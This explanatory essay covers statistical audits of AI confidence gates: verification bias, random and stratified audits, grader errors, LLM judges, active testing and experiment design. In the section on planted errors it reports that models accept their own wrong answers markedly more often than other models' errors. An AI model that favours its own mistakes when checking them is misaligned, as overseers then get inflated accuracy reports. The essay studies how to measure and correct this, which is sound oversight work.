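Of the 55 patients with confirmed disease, 50 had an abnormal scan, so the scan seems to detect 91% of cases. But 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with 40 of the 400 with normal scans. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 estimates how many cases each group would have if every patient had a biopsy. This gives 50 × 100 / 75, or about 67 cases, among patients with abnormal scans, and 5 × 400 / 40, or 50 cases, among those with normal scans. The scan therefore detects about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

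For a gate, low confidence corresponds to an abnormal scan, a check to a biopsy, and an error to the disease. A gate that never checks confident answers is the extreme case, equivalent to doing no biopsies on patients with normal scans. It would seem to detect 100% of errors, because only low-confidence answers were checked, and the correction would have no results from confident answers to scale up.

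The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, who has a biopsy is effectively random. In practice, a patient with a normal scan may have a biopsy because of worrying symptoms, and scaling up would then exaggerate the number of missed cases. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) note in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the data can't show whether the assumption holds. The designer of a gate can make it hold with a *random audit*, which selects confident answers to check at random. Doctors often can't do the same, because putting low-risk patients through a dangerous procedure would be unethical. Answers that users complained about still need checking, but they shouldn't count as part of the random sample.

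The audit should also give confident answers the same check that doubted ones get. De Groot and colleagues reanalysed a study of a simple bedside test for elbow fractures, in which patients with a positive result were due to have an X-ray and those with a negative result a follow-up phone call. The hospital X-rayed 181 of the negative patients anyway. De Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the figures and found that a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported, and below the 97% it was meant to reach. Similarly, if a program checks the doubted answers while a person skims the confident ones, a low error rate among the confident answers may only mean that skimming finds fewer errors.

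### Estimating what the gate missed

Suppose an auditor draws 350 of the 7,000 confident answers by lot, checks them and finds 14 wrong. That is 4%, which implies about 280 errors in all 7,000. With F errors found by the gate, N unchecked answers, and k errors among n audited answers,

share of errors the gate finds = F / (F + N × k / n).

Here the share is 400 / (400 + 280), or about 59%.

This result depends on the sample being random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the labels show from what random sampling adds. The 350 labels alone show only that the 7,000 answers contain between 14 and 6,664 errors, since any of the 6,650 unexamined answers could be right or wrong. Random sampling makes the extremes very unlikely. A 95% interval for 14 errors in 350 runs from about 2.4% to 6.6%, or roughly 170 to 460 errors in the 7,000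 answers, so the gate finds between 46% and 70% of all errors.

The calculation also assumes that both checks catch every error in the answers they examine. If each catches only 80%, the doubted answers contained 500 errors rather than 400, and the confident ones about 350 rather than 280. The gate then found 400 of about 850 errors, or 47%. The estimate applies only to these 10,000 answers, so auditing has to continue if the questions change, just as stopping rules need recalibration on a new task.

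An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If a share e of the confident answers is wrong, the chance of drawing 350 right ones is about (1 − e)³⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 0.9%. The 7,000 answers could therefore still contain up to about 60 errors. (A quick approximation for this limit is three divided by the number of answers audited.)

Cronin and Vickers found medical results that had been published without accounting for this. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because none of the patients who tested negative and then had the full examination had the disease. If just one of them had had it, the rate would have been 70%.

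AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is just as fragile. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which the true AUROC was 0.75 and 10% had the definitive test, mostly those with high screening scores. In five repetitions, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. They estimate that the study was only as precise as one with 100 people who all had the definitive test. An auditor assessing how well a gate's confidence works should therefore look at how many confident errors the audit found, not how many answers the system has handled.

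Testing calibration takes even more data. According to *The Verification Tax* (2026), the smallest difference a test can detect shrinks with the cube root of the sample size for calibration and with the square root for accuracy. Halving that difference therefore takes eight times as many answers for calibration, compared with four times as many for accuracy.

An auditor can check some confident answers at a higher rate than others, as long as they know each answer's chance of selection. Suppose 2,000 of the 7,000 answers are just above the threshold, and the auditor checks 10% of them and 3% of the other 5,000, which is again 350 checks. If ten errors turn up in the first group and four in the second, each of the ten represents 10 errors and each of the four about 33, for an estimated total of about 233. Weighting all 14 errors equally would give 280.

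Choi and colleagues tested audits that divide answers into bands by confidence and label a random sample from each band. Confidence doesn't need to be calibrated for this, because it is only used to sort the answers. They used 200 human labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions, which was 80.5%. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each band in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they took the same number from every band. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence helped only slightly with proportional sampling, and taking equal numbers from every band made the estimate much less accurate.

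### When the audit is wrong

A grading mistake can look like a confident error. In their September 2026 test on trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues checked answers against a list of accepted ones, then inspected every answer marked wrong. The list included "James Hazell" but not "Hazell", and it listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors when the model's answer of eight was correct. After the researchers corrected such cases and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek Flash's measured accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 and Claude Sonnet 5's from 0.88 to 0.919. These changes removed five of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors.

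Grading mistakes like these distort the results most among confident answers, because a model is often sure of a right answer that was marked wrong. The inspection covered only answers marked wrong, so any wrong answer that the list accepted would still count as right.

Suppose the auditor's check catches a share r of the errors and wrongly rejects a share f of the right answers. The true error rate is then

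(observed error rate − f) / (r − f).

The audit rejected 14 of 350 confident answers, or 4%. If it catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 1% of correct ones, the true error rate is 3.8%, or about 266 errors in 7,000 answers. If it mistakenly rejects 3% of correct ones, the true rate is 1.3%, or about 90 errors. When errors are rare, a small rate of false alarms can account for most of the errors an audit reports, so a person should recheck every confident answer the audit rejects.

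Grading mistakes don't explain confident errors in general. For *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), two annotators examined 500 confident errors from five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, without knowing which model had written each one, and confirmed 493 as real. The difference from the trivia test may come from how often the models were right, since right answers marked wrong make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. If a grader wrongly rejects 4% of right answers, a model with 90% accuracy has nearly four false errors for every ten real ones, while a model with 30% accuracy has about one for every 58.

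Using a language model as the auditor saves less human work than one might expect, because people must still label some answers to measure r and f before the formula can correct the result. Choi and colleagues calculated when this takes fewer human labels than having people audit the answers directly. In their most favourable case, with unlimited free judgements from the model, it took fewer for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions and for none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly all of them will usually be correct but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

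### Searching for confident errors

A random audit is a slow way to find very rare errors. Attenberg and colleagues describe a filter for hateful web pages, which make up less than 0.1% of the web. If the filter catches 95% of them, an auditor has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that got through.

The researchers paid people to look for such pages instead. Participants received a small sum for submitting pages and a bonus for each page the filter got wrong, rising to 50 cents if the filter had been completely confident. At first, people mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, which were easier to find, so the researchers set separate tasks for wrongly flagged pages and missed ones. In the hate speech test, 27% of submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% in a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. The filter had been 100% confident in a quarter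 of the errors people found.

Those 27% can't be used to estimate how often the filter is wrong, because people chose the pages hoping they were errors. Researchers can use this kind of search to find confident errors and a random audit to estimate how common they are.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search. Their method has two steps:

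1. Sort the confident answers into groups whose members resemble each other and have similar confidence.
2. Check an answer from each group, then keep choosing the group with the highest sum of its average yield so far and a bonus for having been sampled little.

In one experiment, a classifier trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search for such errors soon concentrated on groups of white and brown dogs and checked white cats less often.

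Lakkaraju and colleagues say this search works only if confident errors cluster and the features used for grouping can distinguish the clusters. Otherwise, it is no better than a blind search. In most of their experiments, they created the errors by removing whole categories from the training data, which makes clusters likely. A model's errors on familiar questions may be much more scattered.

Some confident errors from language models cluster. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a group of 510 answers from a Qwen model with an average confidence of 0.92, but only about 1% of them were right. The researchers inspected 20 of the long answers, and all 20 had hit the 1,024-token limit before the model gave a final answer. A confidence gate at 0.9 could have let many of the 510 answers through. A rule that flags every answer of exactly 1,024 tokens could catch the cut-off ones without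 estimating confidence.

### Letting a second model choose what to audit

*Active testing* combines a search with an unbiased estimate. In Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), *Active Testing*, a second model, called a surrogate, predicts how wrong the first model is likely to be on each item. The auditor still draws items by lot, but with a higher chance for those where the surrogate expects a large error. Each result then gets a weight to correct for this. When the auditor draws item number m of M from a pool of N, and that item had a chance q of being drawn, its weight is

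1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

If every remaining item has the same chance, q is 1 / (N − m + 1) and the weight is 1, as in a plain random audit. An item with a higher chance gets a lower weight.

Kossen and colleagues also used the tested model's own uncertainty to choose the items, which is close to how a confidence gate works. For one image classifier, this gave worse estimates than choosing at random. The model's uncertainty understated its largest errors by orders of magnitude, so the auditor rarely drew those items. Surrogates that made different mistakes from the classifier did better. A random forest, a simpler model that takes less compute, gave the best estimates for that classifier, although it wasn't necessarily more accurate. On larger image collections, active testing with a group of separately trained networks needed between a quarter and a half as many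 labels as random sampling.

They also gave every item a minimum chance of selection, which matters for an audit of confident answers. A wrong answer drawn with a one in 1,000 chance of selection counts as about 1,000 errors, which can ruin the estimate. If confident answers have no chance of selection, the audit misses their errors just as the gate does.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Llama 2 models on text classification. The method reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, and a 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for a model ten times its size. It failed in one case, where the 70-billion-parameter model was both the surrogate and the model under test. Of the 45 examples on which that model did worst, 75% had the wrong label. A search for confident errors will also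 turn up grading mistakes, because a correct answer with a wrong label looks like an error.

### Comparing the policies in an experiment

An audit measures how many errors a gate misses, but it takes a controlled experiment to show whether another policy would have done better with the same resources. None of the published studies discussed so far has run the full comparison, so the design below is a proposal.

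The experiment varies whether the system sets the checking effort before or after the answer, and whether the checker sees the answer. Everything else should stay the same. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists other ways a reviewer can be independent: it may be a different model, have no access to the conversation that produced the answer, have no memory of earlier reviews, or have no reason to defer to the writer. If any of these also varies between conditions, the experiment can't show what caused a difference in the results.

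Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with known answers, each solution takes one unit of compute, and the total budget is 1,300 units. A check uses another unit to solve the question again with the same model in a fresh context. The prompt includes the first answer when it is shown and omits it when it is hidden, and is otherwise the same. Asking for confidence takes 0.02 units per question, which comes out of the gate's budget.

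| When effort is set | Answer shown | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Before, by lot | 300 checks | 300 checks |
| After, lowest confidence first | 280 checks | 280 checks |

Counting the compute used for the first answer and the confidence estimate keeps the comparison fair. A gate that estimated confidence from ten extra samples would use 11,000 units, including the first answers, before it had checked anything. Choosing questions at random is the crudest committed budget, so the experiment should also include a version that picks the questions with the lowest pre-answer confidence and counts the compute used to estimate it.

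The researchers can keep the 1,000 first answers fixed, run both versions of the checker on each one, and use the recorded verdicts to calculate what each policy would have found. This takes 2,000 checks, but it lets them average over many random draws. It also avoids verification bias because every confident answer gets checked.

For each policy, testers should record how many errors it finds, how many right answers it spoils, and the share of errors it catches in each confidence range. Counting only the errors found would favour a checker that rejects everything. Testers should also write down beforehand which results would count against each policy.

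| Choice | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Confidence gate | A committed budget corrects more errors, after subtracting spoiled answers |
| Committed budget | The gate corrects more on every type of question, after the same subtraction |
| Hiding the answer | The catch rate on confident errors is no higher than with the answer shown, or the extra errors found are fewer than the extra answers spoiled |
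| Showing the answer | Hiding it raises the catch rate on confident errors without spoiling more right answers |

A thousand questions may be too few. If the model makes 35 confident errors on them and the checker catches 80% of those errors, the 95% interval for that catch rate extends about 13 percentage points either way. With 140 confident errors, it extends about 7 points. Researchers should also choose any confidence threshold on separate questions, or the gate will look better than it is.

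*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for part of this design from six open models answering questions about medical images. When a model answered wrongly and then retried the question without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Hiding the first answer may therefore help little when the model misreads the image the same way twice.

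A second check can also reject right answers, and one trial shows why this matters. The trial took answers that a model had already approved and asked about a visible detail that would distinguish each answer from an alternative. This withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers and 12.1% of the right ones. The check helped overall because more than half of the approved answers were wrong. At the same rates, it would do more harm than good if fewer than about a third were wrong, which is likely for the confident answers of a good model.

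### Planted errors

Planting known errors is an easier way to test a checker. The researcher knows which answers are wrong and can include as many as the test needs, so grading mistakes and small samples are less of a problem. But planted errors test only the checker. They can't be used to measure how often the model makes confident errors, or whether the gate would have stopped them, because the model didn't produce the planted answers and so had no confidence level for them.

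Planted errors may also be too easy to catch. Gemma endorsed a larger share of its own wrong trivia answers than of plausible planted ones, although the planted set included more questions it could answer. Jin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having every model judge real wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

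Suppose a checker catches 50% of the errors made by other models. If its odds of accepting an error are 2.3 times as high when the error is its own, it catches only about 30% of its own errors. If the odds are 8.5 times as high, it catches about 11%. A test that uses other models' errors could therefore make self-checking look several times better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by planting the model's own past errors, taken from questions with confirmed correct answers, and reporting the catch rate separately for errors the model had been confident in.

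### What a permanent audit costs

A system in use can combine a gate with a random audit by moving some checks to confident answers. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers and 300 checks, the gate assigns every check to the 300 low-confidence answers. Suppose the system instead checks 250 of those 300 and 50 of the 700 confident answers, choosing both sets at random.

| Case | Errors found, gate alone | Errors found, gate with audit | Found by the 50 audit checks |
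|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few confident errors | 80 | about 69 | 2 |
| 2: many confident errors | 80 | about 75 | 8 |
| 3: many confident errors, and doubted ones are hard to catch | 20 | about 25 | 8 |

In case 1, the 250 checks on doubted answers find about 66.7 errors and the audit finds 2. That is about 11 fewer errors per 1,000 answers than if all the checks went to doubted answers. In case 2, the difference is about 5 errors. In case 3, the audit finds at least as many errors as the same checks would find among doubted answers, which also indicates that the gate makes a poor choice of answers to check. With only 50 audited answers, this could be due to chance, but if later batches confirm it, the designer should move more checks to confident answers.

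In practice, the audit may let through fewer extra errors in cases 1 and 2 than the table shows. The table's figures are for a gate that drops 50 doubted answers at random, but the gate could instead drop the 50 with the highest confidence, which are probably less likely to be wrong. The audit can also be smaller. Moving five checks per batch lets through only about one extra error per 1,000 answers in case 1, and after 70 batches the auditor has a sample of 350.
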